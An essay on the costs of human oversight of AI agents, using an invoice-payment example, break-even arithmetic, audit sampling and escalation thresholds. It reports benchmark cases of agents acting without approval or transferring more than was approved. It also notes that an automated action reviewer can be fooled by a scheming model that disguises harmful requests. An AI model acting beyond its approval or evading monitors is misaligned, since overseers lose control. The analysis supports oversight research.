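# Making Human Oversight of AI Cheap Enough to Survive Competition

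## What makes human oversight meaningful, and what it costs

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by people who can correct it, override it or switch it off. When AI systems mostly produced recommendations, people oversaw them by deciding whether to act on each one. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as moving money, sending messages or altering records, and they don't need a person to approve each action. Firms, militaries and public bodies that use agents have to decide whether to require a person's approval anyway, which costs money and slows the work down. Researchers and policymakers disagree about whether the expense and delay are why people are disappearing from such decisions, and whether better tools could reduce both enough to keep people involved.

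Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and sends the money. Sometimes it will make mistakes that any accounts department would recognise. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gave AI agents a wallet and simulated sellers to buy from. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agents already had, they paid again in 52 of 108 cases. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four leading models on 50 simulated banking tasks. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid two equipment suppliers by a total of $21,320, and did so in five of eight attempts. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary invoices, since the first comes from sellers who bill twice and the second from a single difficult task.

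### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares each payment and waits for a clerk to approve it. With a human on the loop, the agent pays without waiting, while a clerk watches the payments and can stop one or halt the agent. With a human out of the loop, the agent pays and nobody watches. A company can combine these arrangements. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology, recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints" such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, which for the invoice agent might mean any payment to a new bank account.

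The vocabulary comes partly from the debate over robotic weapons. When Human Rights Watch classified such weapons by human involvement in 2012, it counted some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because the supervision was so limited that nobody was really in charge. A clerk who watches two thousand payments scroll past in an afternoon is likewise on the loop without really being in charge.

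Keeping a human in the loop also depends on something making the agent wait. Nine of Rupawalla's tasks required the agent to get approval for a specific action and amount. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which the agent acted, it either acted without approval or moved a different amount from the one approved. In one case, Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 when it had permission for $43,650. An instruction to wait is therefore unreliable. The company has a human in the loop only if its payment software holds the money until the clerk releases it.

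In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures by acting before or during the system's work. They use "oversight" for policy and governance, and for review after the fact, which mostly serve to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. On this scheme, a clerk who approves each invoice exercises control, and an auditor who goes through last quarter's payments exercises oversight. Laws and most other writers call both of them oversight. The distinction is still useful because an auditor finds a duplicate payment only after it has been made, so the value of the finding depends on getting the money back. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but the agents in *Agent Money Benchmark* paid through a blockchain, where settled payments can't be reversed.

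### A signature that changes nothing

A clerk can approve every invoice and make no difference. Suppose she has to review 400 in an eight-hour day, which is 72 seconds each. Her screen shows the supplier's name and the total but no purchase order or earlier payments, so she can't spot a duplicate. Even if she did spot one, she would have a reason to let it through if her manager counts held-up invoices against her. She takes the blame for wrong payments, but her approval doesn't change what gets paid.

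Oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, skill, time and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when it is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar standard by asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk. They conclude that the person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to alter what the system does, so a stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which even a normal person can lose when the work is dull. Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to stop the error.

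Human oversight has failed in practice on different parts of this list. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices privacy inside EU institutions, collected several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into three groups, each entitled to different help. Advisers could overrule it, but they had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had, at least in theory, both the power and the understanding to stop a bad notice. But management set volume targets, and many employees passed notices on without checking them properly.

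Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the most basic requirement for oversight. They add that reviewers miss failures either because they overlook them or because they don't understand the system, and that more reviewing helps only with the first problem. A second clerk may catch an error that the first overlooked in a hurry, but even ten clerks will miss it if none of them understands how the agent matches invoices to orders.

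An organisation chart doesn't show whether oversight is meaningful, so someone has to measure it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system, capping each reviewer's workload per shift, and planting false anomalies to see who notices. The planted anomalies matter most because the override rate alone can't show whether a clerk who never rejects an invoice is supervising a flawless agent or has stopped reading.

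### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns part of this into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest. (An agent doesn't fall into that class merely by being an agent, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out.) Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design such systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The people who oversee the system must be in a position to:

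- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" what it produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

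The duty is proportionate to the risk. When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

That list covers information and authority well. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This is too harsh on skills, since Article 26, also in the European Commission's text, obliges the organisation that uses the system to choose people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". But he has a point about attention. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, likewise finds that the Act concentrates on the developer and doesn't deal adequately with design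 and working context as causes of the bias. Neither Article 26 nor the article containing the list mentions time. A company that gave a trained clerk a working stop button and 72 seconds per invoice could argue that it had met the letter of both, although a court could disagree because of the word "effectively".

### The cost of a check

Each condition adds expense or delay. A more skilled clerk earns a higher wage. Getting the information takes minutes, because somebody has to open the purchase order and read it. If the clerk has the authority to stop a payment before it goes out, the payment has to wait for her.

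The cost of a check is the reviewer's paid time plus the value lost while the work waits. A ten-minute check by someone who costs the company $60 an hour takes $10 of paid time. At that pace, a clerk can check 48 invoices in an eight-hour day, so a company that had been giving one clerk 400 a day would need eight more clerks.

The cost of delay is harder to see, and it has little to do with the ten minutes the clerk spends on the check. An invoice may wait in her queue for a week before she opens it. If the supplier offers 2% off for prompt payment and the discount expires during the wait, checking a $500 invoice costs another $10, as much as the clerk's time. For an agent that trades shares, delay could be nearly the whole cost of a check.

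Oversight also puts a strain on reviewers that doesn't appear in payroll. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which heavy oversight of AI tools was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. Hallsworth also cites a recent paper arguing that supervisors become more expensive to pay as the AI gets more accurate. If that is right, checks become more expensive as errors become rarer.

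### When a check pays for itself

Let *e* be the error rate, the share of invoices the agent gets wrong. Let *k* be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the check finds and stops. Let *L* be the firm's loss when an error gets through, and *c* the cost of one check.

Without a check, the firm expects to lose *e* × *L* on each invoice. With a check it pays *c* every time and still loses money on the errors the clerk misses, so its expected cost is *c* + *e* × (1 − *k*) × *L*. The second figure is smaller than the first when

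*c* < *e* × *k* × *L*

A check pays for itself when it costs less than the error rate times the catch rate times the loss the firm would bear from an error.

The idea is much older than AI. In 1986, W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of factory quality, proposed a tipping point at which a plant should switch from inspecting nothing to inspecting everything, as Baudin (2017) recounts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the standard form of the rule to AI answers, sending an answer for review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. This assumes the reviewer catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) allows for errors that survive review and derives a rule for documents such as invoices. That rule reduces to the condition above when the surviving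 errors are written as *e* × (1 − *k*).

Suppose checking an invoice costs $10, the agent gets 5% of invoices wrong, the clerk catches 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the firm $500. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 per invoice, so the firm keeps checking. If a better agent lowers the error rate to 0.5%, the same clerk, still catching 80% of errors, saves only $2 per invoice, and the firm drops the check. If all invoices look equally risky, checking is worthwhile for either all of them or none, so the firm stops entirely once the error rate falls below 2.5%, rather than gradually checking fewer invoices.

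| Case | Error rate | Catch rate | Loss borne | Check saves | Check costs | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 5% | 80% | $500 | $20 | $10 | keep |
| Better agent | 0.5% | 80% | $500 | $2 | $10 | drop |
| Better agent, 90-second check | 0.5% | 80% | $500 | $2 | $1.50 | keep |
| Better agent, perfect clerk | 0.5% | 100% | $500 | $2.50 | $10 | drop |
| Better agent, larger loss | 0.5% | 80% | $3,000 | $12 | $10 | keep |

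A firm or a government that wants the check to survive can lower its cost, raise the catch rate, or make the firm bear more of the loss. These options differ greatly in strength. The catch rate can't go above 100%, so in this example a perfect clerk adds only 50 cents. The cost can fall a long way, provided the 90-second check still catches what the ten-minute one did, which is an assumption built into the table. The loss the firm bears has no upper limit.

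The arithmetic is an illustration. It compares checking the agent with not checking it, and omits the option of not using the agent, although the EDPS checklist treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign that a system isn't ready for use. The arithmetic also assumes that the error rate is known, but a firm must pay for checks to learn whether the rate is low enough to stop checking. By a formula in Lonkar's paper, a firm that wants 95% confidence that its agent errs on fewer than 0.5% of invoices must check about 600 independent ones and find no errors.

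The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the clerk wrongly alters one correct invoice in 200, and each such mistake costs as much as an error by the agent, then with the better agent she does about $2.49 of damage per invoice and prevents $2, so the check would lose money even if the review itself cost nothing. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) builds a review rule that penalizes both the reviewer's misses and her false alarms.

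The condition also undervalues the clerk's review because it treats each invoice as separate, but an agent that records a wrong bank account in March will pay into it in April. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the expected harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that go unreviewed. The all-or-nothing result then no longer holds. In the model's invented example, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions, even when the harm from one action is only about a third of the cost of reviewing it.

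The largest gap is harm to outsiders, because *L* counts only what the firm itself loses. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to credit a business customer for returned goods and collect the processing fees. All four models charged the fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts overall, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short. A bank that made this mistake would be $344.20 better off until the customer noticed. Catching the error would save the bank nothing, so the check would not be worth paying for however far the clerk's ten minutes were cut. It could be worth paying for only if something, such as a refund, a fine or a lost customer, made the $344.20 a loss to the bank and so part of *L*.

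## The case for making oversight cheap

In the invoice example, a quicker check did far more than a perfect clerk to keep checking worthwhile, which is the practical appeal of making oversight cheap. The full argument has four premises:

1. Organisations remove people from AI decisions mainly because checking is slow and costly.
2. The more checking costs, the stronger the pressure to stop.
3. Technical work can make checking much cheaper without letting more errors through.
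4. Organisations will pay for oversight once it costs little enough.

If all four are true, researchers who find cheaper ways to check AI will keep people involved in decisions that would otherwise pass to AI alone.

All four are empirical claims about how organisations behave or what engineers can build. The claim about pressure is the safest because it nearly follows from the break-even condition, but firms may not reason that way. Managers may remove the clerk because they think she adds nothing, in which case halving the cost of her time won't change their decision.

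### When approval becomes a nuisance

Developers who use coding agents already choose how much oversight to accept. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run commands freely. It must wait for the user's approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as fetching a web page. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how users responded to these interruptions. Some switched to a mode with no enforced limits. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority gave Codex standing permission to run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. Others approved commands without fully understanding them, because of fatigue or lack of expertise.

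This is good evidence that interruptions lead people to give up oversight when the person interrupted also chooses the settings. It is weaker evidence about a company that dismisses its invoice clerks, because a manager makes that decision and may have other reasons for it.

Some people who doubt that cheaper oversight would solve the problem still agree that competition erodes oversight. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition to prevail, predicts that oversight "will be removed in the name of efficiency", and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes unverified deployment to the same competitive pressure.

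### The alignment tax

The argument adapts an older one about AI safety in general. An alignment tax is the money, speed or capability that a developer or user gives up by choosing the safer system. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to fellow researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the *alignment tax* page on the forum LessWrong, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Developers can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Making oversight cheap is one way to reduce it.

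By 2017, Christiano had called for alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that a safe system should be about as efficient as the best system anyone could build by any means. Otherwise, he argued, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems, unless developers or governments coordinate to prevent it.

A human check is an awkward alignment tax because the user pays it again with every action. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the tax into lost performance, the expense of developing a safe model, and the time it takes to get one ready. Developers can spread the development expense over everything the model later does, so $10 million of safety training comes to one cent per action over a billion actions. A $10 human check adds $10 to every action, no matter how many actions the model takes.

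The burden of oversight can also grow when the check costs the same. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano points out that the efficiency penalty for involving people rises as AI becomes cheaper relative to human labour. Suppose the invoice agent costs $2 per invoice and the clerk's check costs $10. The company then pays six times as much with the check as without it. If the agent's cost falls to 20 cents and the check still costs $10, the company pays 51 times as much.

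That ratio can mislead, because the agent's cost doesn't affect whether a check breaks even. If a $10 check prevents $20 of losses, a firm that skips it is $10 worse off on every invoice, whether the agent costs $2 or 20 cents, and rivals that keep checking can undercut it. The ratio matters more when somebody else bears the losses, or when errors are so rare or slow to surface that a firm that skips checks can grow for years before the losses catch up with it.

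A check that costs the invoice company $10 and saves it $20 has a tax of minus $10. One LessWrong commenter called a tax of zero a "pipe dream", partly because keeping humans in the loop is slower and more expensive than leaving them out. That is too pessimistic for the invoice company, but the commenter was discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and a person might rarely improve on such a system's decisions. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, is more hopeful and says a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. However, it concerns the cost of building aligned AI, and aligning an agent doesn't make its human reviewer any faster.

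### How cheap is cheap enough

The argument doesn't require oversight to cost nothing. Christiano's Arbital essay measures a system's efficiency against the cheapest system that can do the same task. He thinks society could probably cope if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, but probably not if the difference were tenfold. Informal pressure could offset a small gap, since engineers prefer to work on projects they think benefit people, and regulators would only have to make unsafe projects slightly harder.

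A large productivity gap between safe and unsafe systems compounds. Christiano estimates that a tenfold advantage would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investments by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. The upper figure roughly corresponds to money earning 100% a year instead of 10%, since a sum that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. He concludes that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% of full efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and that researchers don't need to pursue the last few percentage points.

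These thresholds are Christiano's judgment and he doesn't derive them from data, but they show how much the cost of an ordinary check has to fall. If the invoice agent costs $2, a 10% allowance for oversight is 20 cents, which pays for 12 seconds of the clerk's time. That isn't long enough to read a purchase order. She could check one invoice in fifty at her old pace, or check more of them with tools that make each check faster.

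Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, is less hopeful that firms will pay for oversight. He expects keeping a human in the loop to become "really, really expensive", and says developers have too little incentive to invest in safety because it is a common good. A firm might refuse to pay even a small cost if most of the benefit goes to other people. Cheap oversight would still be easier for a government to require, because the firm would gain less by evading the rule.

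### What engineers have managed so far

Overseeing AI still takes a lot of human work that could be reduced. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

OpenAI addressed the approval problem with Auto-review, a second AI agent that judges requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times. Trębacz and colleagues report a roughly 200-fold reduction in stops overall. In tests with invented cases, Auto-review blocked 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped, for instance by weakening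 security settings. The researchers report no figure for people judging the same cases, so these results don't show whether Auto-review catches more or fewer of these actions than people would.

An earlier OpenAI project gave up some catches deliberately. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained an AI reviewer that comments on proposed code changes. They wanted comments that maximise

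*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

where each *P* is a probability and each *C* an amount saved or lost. Take a comment that has an 80% chance of being right about a $50 bug, needs $5 of a developer's time to verify, and does $10 of damage if it is wrong. It is worth $40 − $5 − $2 = $33. A correct comment about a typo might save $1, which doesn't repay the $5 spent reading it.

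Trębacz and colleagues let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". This can increase the total number of bugs caught. For example, a reviewer that finds 70% of bugs and that every developer uses will catch more than one that finds 90% but that half of developers switch off.

Code is relatively easy to oversee because a developer can often test whether a comment is right. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) draws on policing to describe a harder case. When a narrow tool does one technical task, an officer only has to decide whether the result makes sense in context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis, so proper review requires the time and expertise that the police adopted the tool to save. If that holds generally, it will be hardest to make oversight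 quick and easy in work that depends most on judgment.

### Keeping people competitive

Another approach, which researchers call complementarity, is to make people more productive, so that a person working with an AI does better than either alone. *Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) proposes this for AI alignment research. GPT models would be used as raw text predictors instead of being trained into agents that pursue goals, and a human operator would supply the goals. The main example is Loom, a tool that generates several continuations of a text and displays them as a branching tree. The operator chooses a branch and generates again, usually within a paragraph. Oversight is part of the work because the text doesn't continue until the operator chooses a branch.

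NicholasKees and janus concede that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and janus reported that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research. They also foresaw that people would be tempted to record how operators steer the model and then automate the steering. AI companies have since put their effort into building agents, which the two opposed.

A commenter on *Cyborgism* argued that agents would outcompete cyborgs too, because of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a ten-hour project includes one hour of human thought, even an infinitely fast AI can't speed it up more than tenfold. The commenter would be very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by as much as 50%.

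Another commenter conceded that AI acting alone would eventually win, but argued that better tools were worth building because how far human-steered AI could go "isn't set in stone". The arithmetic supports both points. If tools cut the hour of human thought to six minutes, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, which is a great improvement, but there is still a limit. Someone else pointed out that the same bottleneck limits the damage a misaligned cyborg could do.

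The research group Convergence Analysis recommended cyborgism in *Keep humans in the loop* (2023), which Elliot Mckernon wrote from ideas by Justin Shovelain. It uses "loop" to mean any system that people take part in, including companies, governments and armies. It argues that people make these systems less harmful because people care about those they deal with, and a worker may object to an order that would hurt someone. This is a reason to keep people in the loop even where a machine would catch as many errors.

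Mckernon and Shovelain advise automating isolated roles first. We can picture an organisation as a network in which each point is a person and each line joins two people who deal with each other. Someone who does data entry has few lines. A cut vertex is a point whose removal splits the network into separate pieces. Mckernon and Shovelain would automate well-connected cut vertices last. The invoice company could automate the typing of totals early but should keep the clerk who links the suppliers to the warehouse and the managers. If it automates her role anyway, it should make sure a supplier can still reach a person.

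Mckernon and Shovelain illustrate their hypothesis about empathy but don't test it. They also give a cost-cutting firm little reason to follow their advice, since the well-connected clerk may be the one whose salary the firm most wants to save. The advice is more useful to someone who has already decided to pay for some oversight and has to choose where to put it.

### A target for researchers

Researchers can therefore measure human minutes per unit of AI work, at a fixed catch rate. If a tool cuts the invoice clerk's checking time from ten minutes to 90 seconds and she still catches as many errors, it has reduced the human time by 85%. The catch rate has to stay fixed because the clerk could also save time by reading less.

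*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would think them equal, although one needs about a quarter less review. A complete measure would also include how long each review takes.

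The target also has to become stricter as AI does more. Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wants people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Christiano's standard is stricter, since he wants the share of resources spent on alignment to fall towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that better checking alone could achieve this. In its model, human effort on the hardest work is proportional to (*ν* + *c*) × *E*, where *E* is the amount of work, *ν* is how much of it is new, and *c* is the human effort needed to verify each unit. Better tools reduce *c*, but a person must still specify what the new part should be, so human effort keeps growing in proportion to the work.

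Researchers would also have to measure the catch rate more than once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities oversight requires. They want designers to treat overseers' needs as no less important than the agent's capability. A tool that speeds up the clerk's checks might meet the target in its first month and miss it a year later, once she has lost the habit of reading purchase orders herself.

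### What the argument doesn't claim

The four premises don't imply that cheap oversight solves misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing ends that their users don't want. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could make a harmful request look benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Having a person review the same requests wouldn't remove either problem.

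The argument also doesn't imply that people will keep their present share of the work. Christiano expects efficient systems to require "negligible human labor" in the long run. A clerk who checks one invoice in a thousand would do very little of the work, but she might still provide meaningful oversight if she can stop the agent when an invoice looks wrong.

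## Asking a human about fewer decisions

A company whose clerk sees one invoice in a thousand has to decide which one to show her. It can choose at random, which is called audit sampling, or send her the invoices that a rule or a model marks as risky or uncertain, which is called escalation. The company can use random checks to estimate how often its agent makes mistakes, while escalation can stop a particular error before the company pays.

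### Audit sampling

Let *b* be the share of the agent's decisions that are bad. A decision picked at random is good with probability 1 − *b*. If the clerk checks *n* decisions picked independently, all of them are good with probability (1 − *b*)ⁿ, so her chance of seeing at least one bad decision is

1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are bad, a reviewer who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. If 0.01% are bad, that chance falls to about 3%, and she would need to check roughly 30,000 to get back to 95%.

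The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, so the sample doesn't have to grow when the agent does more work. At $10 each, 300 checks a month cost $3,000. For a company that pays 15,000 invoices a month, that is 20 cents per invoice, which just fits Christiano's 10% allowance for a $2 agent. For a company that pays a million, it is 0.3 cents. Few other kinds of human oversight take up a share of the budget that shrinks towards zero as the AI does more.

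The formula assumes that the clerk recognises every bad decision she checks. If she catches only a fraction *k* of them, *b* becomes *b* × *k*. A clerk who catches half of the errors she checks has a 78% chance, instead of 95%, of noticing a problem that affects 1% of decisions in 300 checks.

Most of the value of an audit comes from what the company does afterwards. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 invoices a month, and a software update raises its error rate from 0.5% to 5%. The clerk's 300 checks cover too few invoices to stop many errors directly, but she will find about 15 where she used to find one or two. If the company then withdraws the update, it avoids 4,500 extra errors a month, or $2.25 million at $500 each. If nobody has the authority to withdraw it, the audit prevents very little of that loss.

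Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters. If one payment in a million sends $5 million to a fraudster, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Even a sample of 100,000, which would cost $1 million, would miss it nine times out of ten. If the sample did include the payment, the clerk would probably review it only after the money had gone.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

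Christiano takes sampling much further in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a person's judgment, it predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. It also sends a random sample of these decisions, perhaps 0.001%, to a person, who may answer long afterwards. Nobody approves any action beforehand, even in the sampled cases. The person's answers train the predictor and can also show how often it is wrong.

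A company that pays a million invoices a month would ask a clerk roughly ten questions. It could give the clerk a day for each and still spend only half a cent per invoice. Christiano thinks the extra time could also improve the clerk's judgment, since people make mistakes when they hurry. A large group could even do the reviewing, and Christiano suggests a "democracy-in-the-loop" as an extreme case.

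He gives two reasons to keep asking occasionally. A reviewer who is consulted once a century may forget what the job is, and the predictor needs examples, especially if it has little information about people. Similar systems can share examples, so each one has to ask for fewer.

Christiano acknowledges that the system may wrongly predict that a person would approve. A weak predictor will make mistakes that a real overseer would have caught, but he expects such mistakes to be rare with a strong one. The strong predictor's simulated judgments might even be better than those of a real person who had to answer at once. He proposes testing this by recording decisions, letting people deliberate over them at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person in a hurry better predicts their conclusions.

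That test would need many more reviews than the coin flips produce. If the predictor is wrong about 1% of invoices, ten reviews have only about a 10% chance of including a mistake. Collecting 300 reviews would take 30 million decisions at one review per 100,000. Pooling data across companies would help with common mistakes. But a predictor is most likely to fail on a kind of case it hasn't seen before, which a random sample will rarely contain.

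OpenAI's Auto-review and the automatic permission checks in Anthropic's Claude Code already use a model's answer instead of the user's. Christiano's proposal differs in using a few careful human answers to keep the model's answers accurate.

### Choosing which decisions to escalate

Software that makes an agent pause for approval is easy to get, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that the hard part is deciding which actions should require approval.

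A company can start with rules based on reversibility. It might require human approval for every payment that goes to a new bank account, exceeds $50,000, or uses a blockchain, because it may never get that money back. These rules work even when the agent doesn't notice its mistake, and they cover the $5 million fraud that the random sample missed. But they miss whatever their author didn't foresee. For example, a duplicate $500 invoice from a familiar supplier would pass all three.

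A confidence threshold can catch some of the rest. The agent estimates the probability *p* that its decision is right, and passes the decision to a person when *p* is too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best threshold. If acting on a wrong decision costs *L*, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If a review costs *c*, the agent should escalate when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*, which means when

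*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, the threshold is 98%. If the clerk catches only 80% of errors, a review is worth less, so the threshold falls to 1 − 10/(0.8 × 500), or 97.5%.

To see what the threshold does, suppose the agent processes 10,000 invoices in a month and its confidence estimates are accurate. Its confidence is 99.9% on 8,000 invoices, 98% on 1,600, 90% on 300 and 70% on 100, so it will get about 8, 32, 30 and 30 of them wrong, or 100 in all. The clerk takes ten minutes to check an invoice and catches 80% of the errors in the invoices she checks.

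| Clerk checks invoices with confidence | Checks | Clerk's hours | Errors that get through | Cost of checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 100 | $50,000 |
| below 80% | 100 | 17 | 76 | $39,000 |
| below 97.5% | 400 | 67 | 52 | $30,000 |
| below 99% | 2,000 | 333 | 26 | $33,200 |
| (all) | 10,000 | 1,667 | 20 | $110,000 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 97.5% takes another 50 hours of the clerk's time, costs $3,000 and prevents $12,000 of losses. Raising it to 99% takes another 267 hours, costs $16,000 and prevents only $12,800. A company that had to check every invoice or none would get rid of the clerk, since checking everything costs more than twice as much as checking nothing. With escalation, it keeps her for 67 hours a month. It still lets 52 errors through, because catching more of them would cost more than the losses prevented.

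### When the agent is confidently wrong

This depends on the agent being well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the decisions it is 90% sure of are right. If our agent still gets 10% of those 300 invoices wrong but reports 99% confidence in them, the clerk never sees them. The company saves $3,000 of her time but loses $12,000 to errors she would have caught.

Underconfidence is expensive too. If the agent reports 97% confidence in the 8,000 invoices that it almost always gets right, the clerk spends $80,000 worth of time checking them to stop about six errors worth $3,200. The company will notice that cost in its wage bill, but it may not notice overconfidence unless it also audits a random sample of the invoices that the agent didn't escalate.

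DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of any consistent bias in a model's estimates of its own accuracy, whether they are too high or too low. They measured this bias in eight language models, using records of human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). An average can hide the bias, as it did for GPT-5-mini. Its estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but were as much as 38 percentage points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments.

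The models also differed in how much confidence they needed before acting. Qwen3.5-9B acted more often than not once its accuracy passed about 56%, while GPT-5-nano did so only once its accuracy passed 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted the difference. These small and mid-sized models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the numbers may not apply to stronger models. Still, a company can't assume that a new model will escalate like the old one.

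Training fixed part of this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected cost of acting before deciding, and it then chose correctly in essentially every test, including on film ratings, which it hadn't trained on. However, the prompt gave the likely accuracy of each prediction, and the model still couldn't reliably estimate that itself. Without the information, it invented accuracy figures, and its score fell to about 84%.

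Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* about agents that can hand a task to another agent partway through. Shaikh proves a calibration-dependent limit on the excess cost and concludes that better calibration matters more than smarter task routing.

Learned deferral tries to improve on a fixed threshold by training a model to decide which cases a person should take. The model can learn about the reviewer as well as the agent. If the clerk can't read Polish, sending her a Polish invoice wastes ten minutes, however unsure the agent is. Turan notes that most work on learned deferral treats the human expert as fixed, although real reviewers get tired as requests pile up.

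Turan's own experiment tested escalation on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard. The scoring made it 50 times worse to allow an action that should have been blocked, and five times worse to allow one that needed approval, than to interrupt someone over a safe one. Escalating almost everything scored best. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and gets two percentage points less reliable with each one after that, down to 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan says, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. It still shows why an escalation threshold that ignores the reviewer's workload can make oversight worse.

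### Reading fewer mammograms twice

The best evidence that people can review fewer cases without catching fewer problems comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, and radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

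The system, Transpara, gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after reading the images without the marks.

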